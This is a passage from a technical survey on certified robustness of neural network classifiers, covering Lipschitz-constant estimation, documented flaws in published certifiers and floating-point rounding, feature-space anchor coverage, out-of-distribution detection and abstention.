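| Steps | Power method | Radius it gives | Gram iteration | Radius it gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.012 | 1.49 | 3.606 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 2.059 | 1.46 | 3.138 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 2.241 | 1.34 | 3.014 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 2.612 | 1.15 | 3.0003 | 0.9999 |

The true radius is 1, so every radius in the third column is false and every radius in the last column is valid.

Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) proved in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* that the Gram bound is valid at every step. In their test it reached the limit of numerical precision in under 12 iterations, while the power method had not converged after 2,000. However, Gram iteration multiplies whole matrices, whereas the power method only applies the layer to one vector at a time. The squaring also produces enormous numbers (after ten rounds, 3 becomes 3¹⁰²⁴, or about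 10⁴⁸⁸), so programs rescale the matrix at each round. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) stresses that programs must undo this rescaling at the end, or the result may not be an upper bound.

For a convolution, Delattre and colleagues bound the separate matrix at each frequency, as in the orthogonal layers described earlier, and take the largest bound. This works only if the convolution wraps around at the image edges, but most networks pad the edges with zeros. For example, on a row of three pixels, a filter that subtracts each pixel's left-hand neighbour from it has a spectral norm of 1.732 if the row wraps around but 1.802 if zeros surround it. Using the wrap-around value for the zero-padded layer would understate the layer's Lipschitz constant by about 4%.

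### Flaws in a published certifier

GloRo, the training method of Leino and colleagues, comes with code that certifies individual predictions. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) identifies three flaws in that code, besides its reliance on the power method.

One flaw was in the rescaling step of the power method. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to each vector's length before dividing the vector by the result. This is harmless for ordinary weights, but tiny weights may make the vector's length far smaller than 10⁻⁹, so each division shrinks the vector too much. For a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, the estimate was nearly 6% too low.

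An attacker can make this error much larger with the rescaling described earlier, by halving all the weights in one layer and doubling those in the next. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network to 98.45% accuracy, then repeated this step on its last two layers until the code returned very small constants. The certifier reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a distance of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified test images. So at most about 13% of the 10,000 test images could have been robust at 1.58.

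GloRo's code also mishandled ties. Its extra output is supposed to be the highest score that any rival class could reach, so the code has to exclude the winner. But it excluded every class whose score equalled the winner's. If all the scores were equal, no rivals remained and the code certified the prediction at any distance, even though such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

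The third flaw came from rounding. For a network with weights around 10⁻³⁸, the code computed a Lipschitz constant of exactly zero and certified every output at every distance.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs that code meets its specification. The specification requires that whenever the program certifies an output at distance ε, every input within ε of any input producing that output gets the same class. The proof covers the code itself, so it would have ruled out all three flaws.

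The program uses Gram iteration and computes with exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. After each round, it cuts the fractions to 16 decimal places to keep them short and adds a bound on what it discarded. It finds square roots with Heron's method, which approaches the answer from above. For each pair of classes, it then multiplies the norms of all layers except the last by the final layer's pairwise constant.

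Computing the constants this way takes much longer than with the original code, but it is done only once per network. It took 17 minutes for an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, whose inputs are about four times as large. Certifying each prediction then takes about 8 milliseconds. The exact method certified 95.74% of the MNIST test images at a distance of 0.3, only 0.02 percentage points fewer than the original code did on the same network.

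The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. Its CIFAR-10 network has 57.7% accuracy, so the much more accurate networks of 2025 and 2026 still lack a certifier of this kind. The proof also assumes a few standard facts about matrices and, more importantly, that the network itself computes in exact arithmetic.

### Rounding in the certifier and in the network

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps about 16 significant digits in float64, 7 in float32 and 3 in float16. Rounding can therefore affect both the computed radius and the network's scores.

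Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, showed that floating-point rounding can make the computed radius too large. Even for linear classifiers, whose radius has an exact formula, they found inputs just inside the computed radius that changed the prediction. Their search found such inputs for over half of the random linear classifiers they tried and for up to 15% of images with an MNIST neural network. For these figures they measured the size of the change in ordinary floating point. The rates were lower, though not zero, when they used a guaranteed upper bound on the size instead. They recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and always rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up. Subtracting a small constant from the radius is not a sound alternative, because the rounding error grows with the number of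 features and operations.

Exact fractions also solve this problem, but they don't prevent rounding in the network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, showed that the slack in global Lipschitz bounds, which are usually loose, is not always enough to absorb this rounding. He looked for false certificates from the Dafny program on its three image networks, and found 30 for each network at every precision he tried. The certified distances were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 for float32, and between about 0.0004 and 0.009 for float16. The largest float16 distance is about 6% of the distance at which researchers usually certify CIFAR-10 networks, so rounding is a more practical concern in float16.

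At the usual distances, a search of ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates for these networks in float32. But an attacker who controls the weights can make rounding errors much larger. In float32, numbers near a million are spaced 0.0625 apart, so adding a million to 0.3 and then subtracting it gives 0.3125. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and adjusted the output layer to cancel it. Accuracy hardly changed, and neither did the Lipschitz constants, which don't depend on biases. The exact certifier still certified 9,549 test images at a distance of 0.3, and at least 24 of those certificates were false. On similarly altered networks for Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, at least 204 and 370 certificates were false.

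No larger Lipschitz constant can fix this, because the rounded network isn't a Lipschitz function. Two inputs that are almost identical can round to scores a fixed step apart. Murray instead keeps the constant for exact arithmetic and adds separate limits on the rounding error. His condition for certifying a distance ε is

margin − L × ε − E_centre − E_ball > 0

for every rival class. Here the margin is the gap that the rounded network actually produced, and L is the most that the exact gap can fall per unit of distance. E_centre limits the rounding error in the gap at the certified input, and E_ball limits it at any other input within ε. In the cat-and-dog example, with a gap of 6 that falls by at most 2 per unit, rounding errors of up to 0.1 in each place would reduce the radius from 3 to 2.9. The program must also check that no number in the network can grow too large for its format.

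Murray's certifier rejected all the counterexamples he had found. The next table shows the share of test points it certified in float32. EMNIST is a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes. The last column uses extra measurements from a float64 run of the same network to tighten the error limits.

| Network | Distance | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
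|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| EMNIST | 0.3 | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

CIFAR-10 loses the most because its inputs are long vectors, which increases the bounds on rounding error, and its certified distance is short, which makes L × ε small. The EMNIST network has the same hidden layers but loses only about one point. Rounding caused no loss at float64, but the method could not certify any inputs at float16.

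Murray runs Gram iteration in float64 and adds a proven bound on its rounding error. Compared with exact fractions, this cut the time for the CIFAR-10 constants from many hours to 19.5 seconds. He checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the program is ordinary Python code without a machine-checked proof.

A guarantee for a head on top of a frozen encoder needs a rounding correction only for the head's arithmetic. The head takes the encoder's rounded features as its input, so rounding inside the encoder cannot make the guarantee false, provided the program measures distances between the vectors the head receives.

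### Networks that depend on where they run

Rounding also depends on the order of the additions. In float32, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 from left to right, but subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order on each run. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behaviour depends on such features of the deployment environment. They could make every verifier they tested give a wrong result, because each one analysed the network as a mathematical function rather than as the program that would run.

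Murray's error bounds for sums hold for any order of the additions, which removes one source of this problem. They don't cover specialised chips or operations that hardware merges into one step. Anyone relying on a certificate for a network from an untrusted source therefore needs to know the network's weights and the software and hardware it will run on.

### Checks a reviewer can run

The simplest check is to attack the certified points. An attack at the same distance and in the same norm cannot change a prediction whose certificate is true, so one successful attack on a certified point shows that the certifier is wrong. For the same reason, accuracy under attack cannot be lower than certified robust accuracy if the certifier is sound. For the MNIST network that Tobler and colleagues certified with their Dafny program, 97.5% of predictions survived their attacks and the program certified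 95.7%, which is consistent with a sound certifier. The GloRo demonstration, with 98.42% certified and at most 13% robust, would have failed this check.

Passing a test against attacks is weaker evidence than failing one, since attacks can miss counterexamples. In a 2023 verification competition, the tool Marabou verified every instance of a vision-transformer benchmark that no participant could falsify, and the organisers later found that its results were unsound. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore trained 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples that standard attacks do not find. A verifier that certifies any of these cases has a bug. The test exposed bugs in three established verifiers, including Marabou and α,β-CROWN. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a version of this benchmark in which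 every instance has a counterexample.

A reviewer can base small tests on the flaws in GloRo. Halving one layer's weights and doubling the next layer's should leave every radius almost unchanged, and an input with tied scores should never receive a certificate.

The Lipschitz constant can be checked by computing each layer's norm in two ways. The power method gives a lower bound on the true norm, and Gram iteration gives an upper bound. If the constant in the certificate is below the lower bound, the certificate is unsound. If the two bounds nearly agree, there is little room for error. Both methods should use the layer's actual padding. For convolutions that wrap around, *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) offers another upper bound, computed from reshaped versions of the filter. Simple formulas such as the Frobenius norm always give valid upper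 bounds, but very loose ones. On Murray's networks, they overestimated each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16.

This check is also worth running on networks whose layers are designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Brau and colleagues point out that LipNeXt trains in reduced precision to save computation, so its constant depends on the arithmetic used throughout training. The norms should come from the weights as stored for deployment. Converting a float32 network to float16 changes the weights, so the converted network needs new constants and rounding limits. Murray found that TensorFlow replaces extremely small float32 numbers with zero, which his main theorem does not allow for. He extended the theory to cover this, but without a machine-checked proof.

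Finally, the certificate has to account for preprocessing. Many programs subtract an average from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation before the image reaches the network. If the standard deviation is 0.25, the division multiplies all distances by 4, so a radius of 0.4 at the network's input is 0.1 in the original pixel values. If the channels have different standard deviations, 1 divided by the smallest is a safe Lipschitz constant for this step. Murray's radius of 0.1 for a particle physics dataset is in standardised units, so the same radius allows different physical changes in different measurements.

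## Finding which test points the training data cover in feature space

An anchor's guarantee covers the test points that lie within its certified radius in feature space. Finding these points takes little more than running the feature map once on each test point.

### Checking a test point

Start by fixing the feature map and the head. Next, compute the margin m_i of each anchor, using only training examples that the head classifies correctly. Then find a sound bound L_M on how much the margin can change per unit of distance between features. For a linear head and an anchor of class c, the largest of the lengths ‖w_c − w_k‖ over all rival classes k is such a bound. Finally, run the feature map on the test point and measure the distance d_i from its features to those of each anchor. Anchor i covers the test point if

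m_i − L_M × d_i > 0

The left-hand side is a lower bound on the margin of the anchor's class at the test point. If it is positive, that class must have the highest score there.

In the running example, the anchor has features (2, 0.5) and a margin of 3.5, and L_M is 2.236. A test point at a distance of 1.0 has a margin of at least 1.26, so the anchor covers it. At a distance of 2.0, the lower limit is −0.97, so the anchor does not cover the point. The prediction can stay the same even when the limit is negative. The point (4, 0.5) is 2 units from the anchor, and its scores are 8 and 0.5, so it is further from the decision boundary than the anchor is. The point (0.21, 1.39) is also 2 units away, but in the worst direction, and the head assigns it to the other class.

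A farther anchor can cover a point that the nearest anchor does not. With the same L_M, an anchor at a distance of 0.5 with a margin of 1 gives a limit of −0.12, while one at a distance of 1.2 with a margin of 3.5 gives 0.82. A program that checks only the nearest anchor would miss this coverage. Two anchors of different classes can never cover the same point, because the head would have to assign it both classes, so a program that reports such a case has a bug.

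Using one constant for all rivals can lose coverage when some classes are very similar, as the generic formula did in the earlier example with a third class. It is better to test each rival j separately, requiring the anchor's gap to j to exceed ‖w_c − w_j‖ × d_i.

Many systems scale feature vectors to length 1 before measuring distances. This is safe only if the head also receives the scaled vectors. Suppose a head takes a single feature x and gives class 1 a score of x and class 2 a constant score of 4. The values 3 and 6 both become 1 after scaling, so the distance between them is zero, but the head puts them in different classes.

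### What an anchor adds to a forward pass

Once the feature map has computed a test point's features, running the head on them takes almost no extra computation. This gives the prediction and the point's own distance to the decision boundary, whether or not any anchor covers the point. *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (Liu and Qin, 2024) applies the pairwise formula to each test point. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, inference took 0.53 milliseconds per image with or without this step, while finding the distance by iterative search took 992 milliseconds.

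The forward pass also gives a more precise margin than the anchor does. In the running example, the test point (2, 1.5) is 1 unit from the anchor, which guarantees a margin of at least 1.26. Running the head on the test point gives scores of 4 and 1.5, so the actual margin is 2.5.

The anchor is a nearby example whose label someone has checked, but the test point may have a different true label. The anchor's guarantee also holds for every feature vector in the ball, so one can examine the region before any test point arrives.

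Being close to an anchor is also some evidence that an input resembles the training data, whereas being far from the decision boundary is not. Liu and Qin found that features far from the average of the training features tend to lie further from the decision boundaries, whether or not the images are familiar. A very unusual input can therefore have a large certified radius. To detect images from classes absent from training, they had to divide the average distance to the boundaries by the distance from the training average. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar CIFAR-10 images, the detector still accepted 31% of the unfamiliar images.

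### When every consistent head must agree

The test above concerns one trained head. Khosravani asks when every head that fits the labels would give the same answer. A person labels a few points from a fixed unlabelled pool to serve as anchors. A head is consistent if its margin at each anchor i is at least m_i and its margins change no faster than the Lipschitz constants allow. The trained head is consistent.

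For every pool point and class, the method computes a lower and an upper limit on the margin, which Khosravani calls envelopes. The lower limit for "cat" is the largest value of m_i − L_M × d_i among the cat anchors. The upper limit comes from the anchors of other classes. At a dog anchor with margin m, the dog score exceeds the cat score by at least m, so the margin of "cat" there is at most −m. At distance d from that anchor, it is at most −m + L_M × d.

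Suppose L_M is 2, a cat anchor with a margin of 6 lies 2 units from the pool point, and a dog anchor with a margin of 4 lies 5 units from it. The margin of "cat" is then at least 6 − 4 = 2 and at most −4 + 10 = 6. The margin of "dog" is at least 4 − 10 = −6 and at most −6 + 4 = −2. So every consistent head predicts "cat". The method outputs a label if the upper limits rule out every other class, or if one class's lower limit is high enough and exceeds every other class's upper limit. Otherwise it abstains.

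A positive lower limit on a class's margin settles the label, because a positive margin means by definition that the class has the highest score. The simple coverage test is therefore enough in this case, although Khosravani writes that the upper limits are also needed. The upper limits can help only if the classes have different constants. Suppose the margin of "cat" can change by at most 4 per unit of distance, but the margins of "dog" and "fox" by at most 2. A cat anchor with a margin of 6, at a distance of 2 from the test point, gives "cat" a lower limit of −2, which does not settle the label. The same anchor gives "dog" and "fox" an upper limit of −2, so neither can have the highest score and the label must be "cat".

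This cannot happen with the constants of a linear head. Let "fox" be the class whose weights lie furthest from those of "cat", so that its constant is at least as large as the constant for "cat". Any anchor close enough to rule out "fox" is therefore either a cat anchor that covers the point or an anchor of a third class that also rules out "cat". For linear heads, the simple test finds every point that the upper limits would.

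All consistent heads agree at covered points, so retraining the head does not change its predictions there if the new head's margins at the anchors are at least as large as the old ones and its Lipschitz constants are no larger. Both conditions can be checked without test data.

Khosravani proves that adding covered points as new anchors, with only their guaranteed margins, leaves the set of consistent heads unchanged, so it does not extend the guarantee. In the running example, the test point at distance 1.0 has a guaranteed margin of 1.26, which gives it a radius of 0.57, so it covers nothing beyond the original radius of 1.57. Using measured margins extends the coverage. The point (2, 1.5) has a measured margin of 2.5 and a radius of 1.12, so it covers (2, 2.5), which is 2 units from the original anchor. However, nobody has labelled (2, 1.5), and each further step moves farther from an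 example with a known label.

### How much a few labels can cover

Khosravani measured coverage on the test images of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The feature map was a ResNet-18 trained on the training images, with its 512-dimensional feature vectors scaled to length 1. The table shows the largest share of the pool the method could cover for each number of labels and each of three ways of choosing which points to label.

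| Dataset | How the points were chosen | 0.5% labelled | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Greedy | 80.4% | 82.5% | 80.8% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 51.5% | 69.2% | 74.9% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Farthest first | 13.9% | 21.3% | 29.7% | 42.1% |
| SVHN | Greedy | 77.9% | 72.1% | 68.2% | 60.8% |
| SVHN | Random | 68.2% | 62.6% | 77.9% | 84.4% |
| SVHN | Farthest first | 33.6% | 39.7% | 56.8% | 58.0% |

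The greedy method draws a ball of fixed radius around every pool point and repeatedly picks the point whose ball contains the most points not yet inside a chosen ball. With 50 labels it covered 80% of CIFAR-10, and with 131 labels it covered 78% of SVHN. The farthest-first method repeatedly picks the point farthest from those already chosen. This probably favours outliers with few neighbours, which would explain its low coverage.

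On SVHN, greedy coverage fell from 78% to 61% as the number of labels rose tenfold. With a fixed head, adding an anchor cannot reduce coverage, but Khosravani also changed the head with each set of labels, which changed the margins and the constants.

These pools contained no distribution shift. The test images came from the same source as the images that trained the feature map, so the results mostly show how tightly a trained network clusters familiar images. The method could still be useful under shift, because a person could label a few dozen images from the new data and use them as anchors. Khosravani did not test this.

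Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks*, calculate how many training examples are enough to cover new data from the same distribution. Suppose every anchor covers a radius r, and N balls of radius r/2 together contain most of the data. Any training example in one of these balls covers the whole ball, since no two points in it are more than r apart. If each ball contains at least a share β of the data, the chance that m random examples all miss a particular ball is at most e^(−βm). All N balls then contain an example with probability at least 1 − γ if

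m ≥ (1/β) × ln(N/γ)

For example, if 900 balls contain 95% of the data and each contains at least 0.1%, about 11,400 training examples are enough to cover that 95% with 99% probability.

The number can be far larger if the data are spread out. Balcan and colleagues also give a bound that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions over which the features effectively spread. If the features span five times the radius and spread over ten dimensions, the bound exceeds 10 billion examples. Anchors can therefore cover most of a dataset only if the feature map gathers each class into fairly tight clusters. The calculation also fails under shift, because the new data may fall where the training distribution has no examples.

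### Prototypes as anchors

A prototype classifier learns one or a few points per class in feature space, rather than storing thousands of anchors, and gives each input the class of the nearest point. Its Lipschitz constant can be bounded without using any weights, because if the features move by a distance d, the distance to any prototype changes by at most d. The nearest prototype of another class is farther away than the nearest prototype of the predicted class, and the gap between these two distances shrinks by at most 2d. Half of that gap is therefore a certified radius in feature space.

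For two prototypes and Euclidean distance, the exact radius is the distance to the line or plane halfway between them. With prototypes at (0, 0) and (4, 0), the point (1, 2) is 2.24 from the first and 3.61 from the second. Half the difference between these distances is 0.68, but the exact radius is 1, the distance to the halfway line.

In *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, Khalid and Paaßen put such a classifier, with one prototype per class, on top of a small convolutional network. To limit the network's Lipschitz constant, they add random noise to each image during training and penalise the network if the features move further than the image did. This limits the constant only near the training images, which leaves the network more freedom than a global limit would.

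The penalty encourages a Lipschitz constant of 1 but doesn't guarantee it, because random noise rarely points in the steepest direction. For example, if a feature map stretched distances twentyfold along one of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image and halved them along all the others, its true constant would be 20, but only about 2 in 100 random changes to the image would be stretched beyond the limit of 1.

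Khalid and Paaßen tested their networks with the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack. Networks with both prototypes and the penalty were consistently more accurate under this attack than networks with only one or neither. Without an attack, accuracy was about 98% on MNIST and 70% on CIFAR-10. Stronger attacks might fool the networks with smaller changes to the input, and a certificate would need a sound bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, for example from orthogonal layers.

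### Checking whether the distance is normal

A covered point can still be unusual. In the running example, a test point 1.0 from its anchor is covered. But if most cats in the training data have another cat within 0.3 units, that distance is more than three times what is usual. The SPADE detector in *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues, 2025) is based on such distances and doesn't use margins.

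SPADE scales all feature vectors to length 1 and measures the distance from each training example to its k-th nearest neighbour in the same class. For each class, it fits a probability distribution to the distances above a threshold. The fit needs only a few parameters because, according to extreme value theory (the statistics of rare large values), the upper tails of many different distributions approach the same family of curves. At test time, SPADE measures the distance from the test point to its k-th nearest neighbour in the predicted class. It abstains if the probability of a distance at least this large under the fitted distribution is below a chosen value τ.

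SPADE sets its threshold from training distances, so the threshold controls how often it rejects familiar inputs. Its rejection rate on unfamiliar inputs depends on where the feature map places them.

Atienza and colleagues also derive a guarantee against adversarial examples. Suppose an attacker changes a training photograph of a cat until the classifier answers "dog" and SPADE accepts it. The changed photograph's features must then be within some distance a of a dog's. If cats and dogs are at least a distance b apart in feature space, with high probability, the attacker must have moved the features by at least b − a. If the feature map has Lipschitz constant K, the photograph itself must have changed by at least

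(b − a)/K

This has the same form as dividing a certified radius by the feature map's Lipschitz constant, but it uses a typical distance between classes instead of the margin.

A global K would usually be far too large, so Atienza and colleagues use local constants near the training images. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, these were between about 14 and 16, and the bound for a representative image was about 0.0017. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one colour value of one pixel by a single brightness level moves an image by 0.0039. Different 8-bit images are therefore always more than 0.0017 apart, so the bound does not rule out any attack on an ordinary image file. The figures also imply that b − a is only about 0.025, on a scale where the largest possible distance is 2, so the bound would be tiny even with a constant of 1.

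SPADE is more useful for detecting images from classes outside ImageNet. The next table compares it with two simpler methods on this task. Each figure is the chance that the method ranks a random image from outside ImageNet's classes as more unusual than a random image from within them, so 50% is no better than guessing. The first two datasets contain images similar to those in ImageNet.

| Unfamiliar images | SPADE | Distance to nearest neighbours, any class | Highest softmax probability |
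|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 61.9% | 62.8% | 72.5% |
| NINCO | 78.0% | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| iNaturalist | 85.3% | 84.6% | 87.8% |
| Textures | 95.9% | 96.1% | 82.8% |
| OpenImages-O | 85.8% | 86.4% | 85.2% |

The fitted distributions did not improve on plain nearest-neighbour distances here. Atienza and colleagues suggest this is because each distribution uses examples from only one class. But SPADE needs fewer examples overall. When they kept only a small part of the training set, its results on CIFAR-100 stayed stable, while the nearest-neighbour method got much worse.

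The feature map mattered more than the distance rule. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and Tiny-ImageNet as the unfamiliar data, SPADE scored 76% with features from a VGG-16 network, 90% with a ResNet-18 and 96% with a vision transformer. On CIFAR-10 images with small adversarial changes, it scored 86%, but a threshold that rejected 95% of them would also have rejected 54% of unaltered images.

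These benchmarks mostly test whether a detector recognises new classes. A photograph of a known class in unusual light may also have features far from the training data. SPADE would then abstain, even if the classifier's answer was right.

### Replacing the constant with an average

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, replace the Lipschitz constant with an average. For each pair of data points that get different predictions, they divide the difference in loss by the distance between the two points in a chosen hidden layer. A network is "knowledge continuous" if the average of this ratio is below some number ε.

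The approach suits language models because sentences have no natural distance in input space. "I am happy" and "I am sad" differ by one word, which matters for judging sentiment but not for identifying sentence structure. Distances in a hidden layer instead depend on what the network has learned. The average can also be finite for transformers, even though their attention layers have no global Lipschitz constant.

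An average constrains individual points much less than a bound does, but it still limits the number of bad pairs. Among pairs drawn in this way, at most a fraction εδ/η are closer than δ and differ in loss by more than η. With ε = 0.1, δ = 1 and η = 0.5, that is 20%. If one pair in 10,000 has a ratio of 1,000, such pairs add only 0.1 to the average, so the network can still be very steep in places.

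Sun and colleagues claim a stronger result about the points near any chosen reference set. They conclude that, if distances in the layer are unbounded, at most a share εδ/(η(1 − P)) of the nearby points have a loss that differs from that of the data as a whole by more than η on average, where P is the reference set's share of the data.

The formula is false for small reference sets. Suppose 1% of the data lie at one point in feature space and the network misclassifies them with a loss of 1. The other 99% lie 10 units away and have a loss of 0. The average ratio is 0.1, so with the same δ and η the formula allows about 20% of the points near the small group to have an unusual loss, but all of them do. The proof needs a lower limit on how much of the data lies near the reference set, and the limit it uses is too high when the set is small. This gap is serious because a small group in the training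 data may become a large one under distribution shift.

In experiments on several language models that classified film reviews, the measure explained 35% of the variation in how often TextFooler, an attack that replaces words, succeeded. Sun and colleagues also added the measure to the training loss. The language model BERT's accuracy under TextFooler then rose from 47.9% to 75.1%, and its accuracy on unaltered reviews rose slightly. On ANLI, a set of difficult questions about whether one sentence follows from another, BERT gained between about 1 and 12 points.

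### Why a classifier needs to abstain

A head that cannot abstain must assign a class to every feature vector, including those far from all training data. Balcan and colleagues show that this is a weakness if small changes to an input can move its features very far. They consider an attacker who can move the features any distance, but only along one random direction. Any classifier that never abstains has at least one class where this attacker has at least about a 50% chance of causing a misclassification on almost every example, however well the feature map separates the classes.

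In an enormous ball centred on the data, at least one class, say "cat", takes up no more than half of the volume. Every cat photograph lies very close to the centre relative to the ball's radius, so moving from it in a random direction by a random distance leads to a random place in the ball, which belongs to another class at least half of the time. Moving the decision boundary to give cats more of the volume leaves less for the other classes.

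Abstaining removes most of this risk. Balcan and colleagues analyse a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example if it lies within a distance t, and abstains otherwise. The attacker then has to land within t of an example with the wrong label. If there are m training examples, n feature dimensions, and a distance r to the nearest example of another class, the chance that a random direction allows this is at most

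m × (t/r)^(n−1)

With 50,000 examples and t equal to half of r, the bound is about 10% in 20 dimensions and effectively zero in 512. The rule of answering only for points that an anchor covers is similar, except that each anchor has its own radius.

Balcan and colleagues tested the nearest-neighbour rule on CIFAR-10 with features trained to bring images of the same class together. The attacker succeeded on every image against a linear head and on 33.4% against the rule with t = 2. Deleting every training example within 2 units of an example from another class cut the attacker's success rate against the rule to 4.8%. The rule abstained on 3.3% of unaltered images and misclassified another 4.1%. Removing anchors that lie close to another class may therefore be worth the lost coverage.

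Real attackers can choose their direction, and with a frozen encoder they may still need only a tiny change to reach the ball of a wrong anchor. The result is more reassuring for shifts without an attacker. If a change in equipment moves the features in a direction unrelated to the class positions, it is much more likely to move them out of all the balls than into a wrong one.

A classifier can also abstain without any anchors. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) shows that if a change of at most ε flips a prediction, the changed input's margin is at most √2 × L × ε. Rejecting every input with a margin that small therefore catches every successful attack of size at most ε. On CIFAR-10 with SortNet, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, this rule rejected 10.5% of unaltered images for ε = 0.1, 31.5%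 for ε = 0.3 and 95% for ε = 1.

This rule is the same as rejecting inputs whose own certified radius is at most ε. Yet Zhang and colleagues report that a detector based on SortNet's certified radius rejected 22% of unaltered images at ε = 0.1, so the two detectors must compute the radius differently.

For ordinary networks, the method replaces L with an estimate from points near the input. On a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, one version of the resulting detector rejected every successful attack of size 0.1 in the tests, along with 29.5% of unaltered images. About 76% of the attacks also met a condition that guarantees rejection. But checking that condition requires the original image, before the attack, so a deployed system can't tell which of its rejections are guaranteed.

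## Deciding whether an unchanged decision is a correct one

The head classifies every anchor correctly, so at a covered test point it predicts the anchor's true label. That prediction is wrong exactly when the test point has a different true label. For example, if anchors cover 800 of 1,000 test photographs and 40 of those 800 show a different animal from their anchor, the classifier makes exactly 40 errors on the covered photographs.

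This count does not depend on margins, radii or Lipschitz constants, so a stronger guarantee would not remove the 40 errors. Retraining the head would not remove them either if the new head is still consistent with the anchors.

### Classes that lie far apart

A dataset is *r-separated* if any two examples with different labels are at least 2r apart. If the training and test data together are r-separated in feature space, a test point less than 2r from an anchor has the same label as the anchor, so the prediction is correct at every covered point within that distance. The certified radius may be larger than 2r, since the decision boundary can be far from the data, but an anchor 2r or more away does not determine the test point's label. Training data alone cannot confirm that the combined data are r-separated, because the new data might include dogs that lie closer to the training cats than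 any training dog does.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang and colleagues prove that if examples of different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is both accurate and stable. It scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest example that the class can produce, divided by r, and predicts the class with the lowest score. At an example of class "cat", the cat score is 0 and every other score is at least 2. Each score changes by at most 1/r per unit of distance, so at any point closer than r to that example, the cat score is below 1 and the others are above 1. The classifier is therefore correct on every example and at every point closer than r to one. If cats and dogs are at least 0.2 apart, r can be 0.1, and each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 10.

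The proof uses the distance to every example that a class could produce, but a real classifier has only the training examples. With those alone, the construction becomes the nearest-neighbour rule, which can make mistakes even when the classes are separated. For example, a new cat may be 0.5 from the nearest training cat and 0.4 from the nearest training dog, even though no cat and dog are closer than 0.2.

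Neural networks also fall short of what the theorem allows. Yang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with changes of up to 0.031 per pixel value, several times smaller than the distances between classes in that dataset. An ordinary network had 93.8% accuracy without an attack and 0% under it. TRADES, a training method that penalises changes in the prediction around each example, gave 84.5% without an attack and 48.6% under it. The TRADES network withstood the attack on about 91% of the training images, so it had learned a stable boundary around them, but this did not carry over well to new images. Adding dropout raised accuracy under attack to 52.3%. These test images came from the same distribution as the training images, and a shift can only make the problem harder.

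### What a feature map has to do

In *Beyond Discrepancy*, Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024) give conditions under which labels carry over from the training distribution (the source) to a new one (the target). They look for a suitable feature map in a given set of candidates.

A feature map *preserves the source* if the best classifier on the features makes no more errors on the source than the best classifier on the inputs, and if the classes remain some distance ρ apart in feature space. It *contracts* the source and target distributions if the features of every target point are less than cρ from those of some source point, for a fixed c < 1/2. It *unifies* them if any source point and target point whose features are less than ρ/2 apart have the same most probable label.

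If a map does all three, a classifier that takes a majority vote among the nearest labelled source points in feature space approaches the lowest possible error on the target as the training set grows, without any target labels. Contraction ensures that each target point has source points nearby, and unification ensures that those points have the right label.

Such a map is hard to recognise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues illustrate this with points in a plane and two candidate maps, one that keeps only the horizontal coordinate x and one that keeps only the vertical coordinate y. Suppose x describes the background of a photograph and y describes the animal, so the map that keeps y is the right one. The table gives coordinates that produce each of their three cases.

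| Training cats | Training dogs | New photographs | What rules out x |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (−1, 1) | (1, −1) and (−1, −1) | (10, 1) and (10, −1) | Labelled training data, because x does not separate cats from dogs |
| (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (10, 1) and (10, −1) | Unlabelled new data, because x puts them 9 units from any training photograph |
| (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | Only labelled new data |

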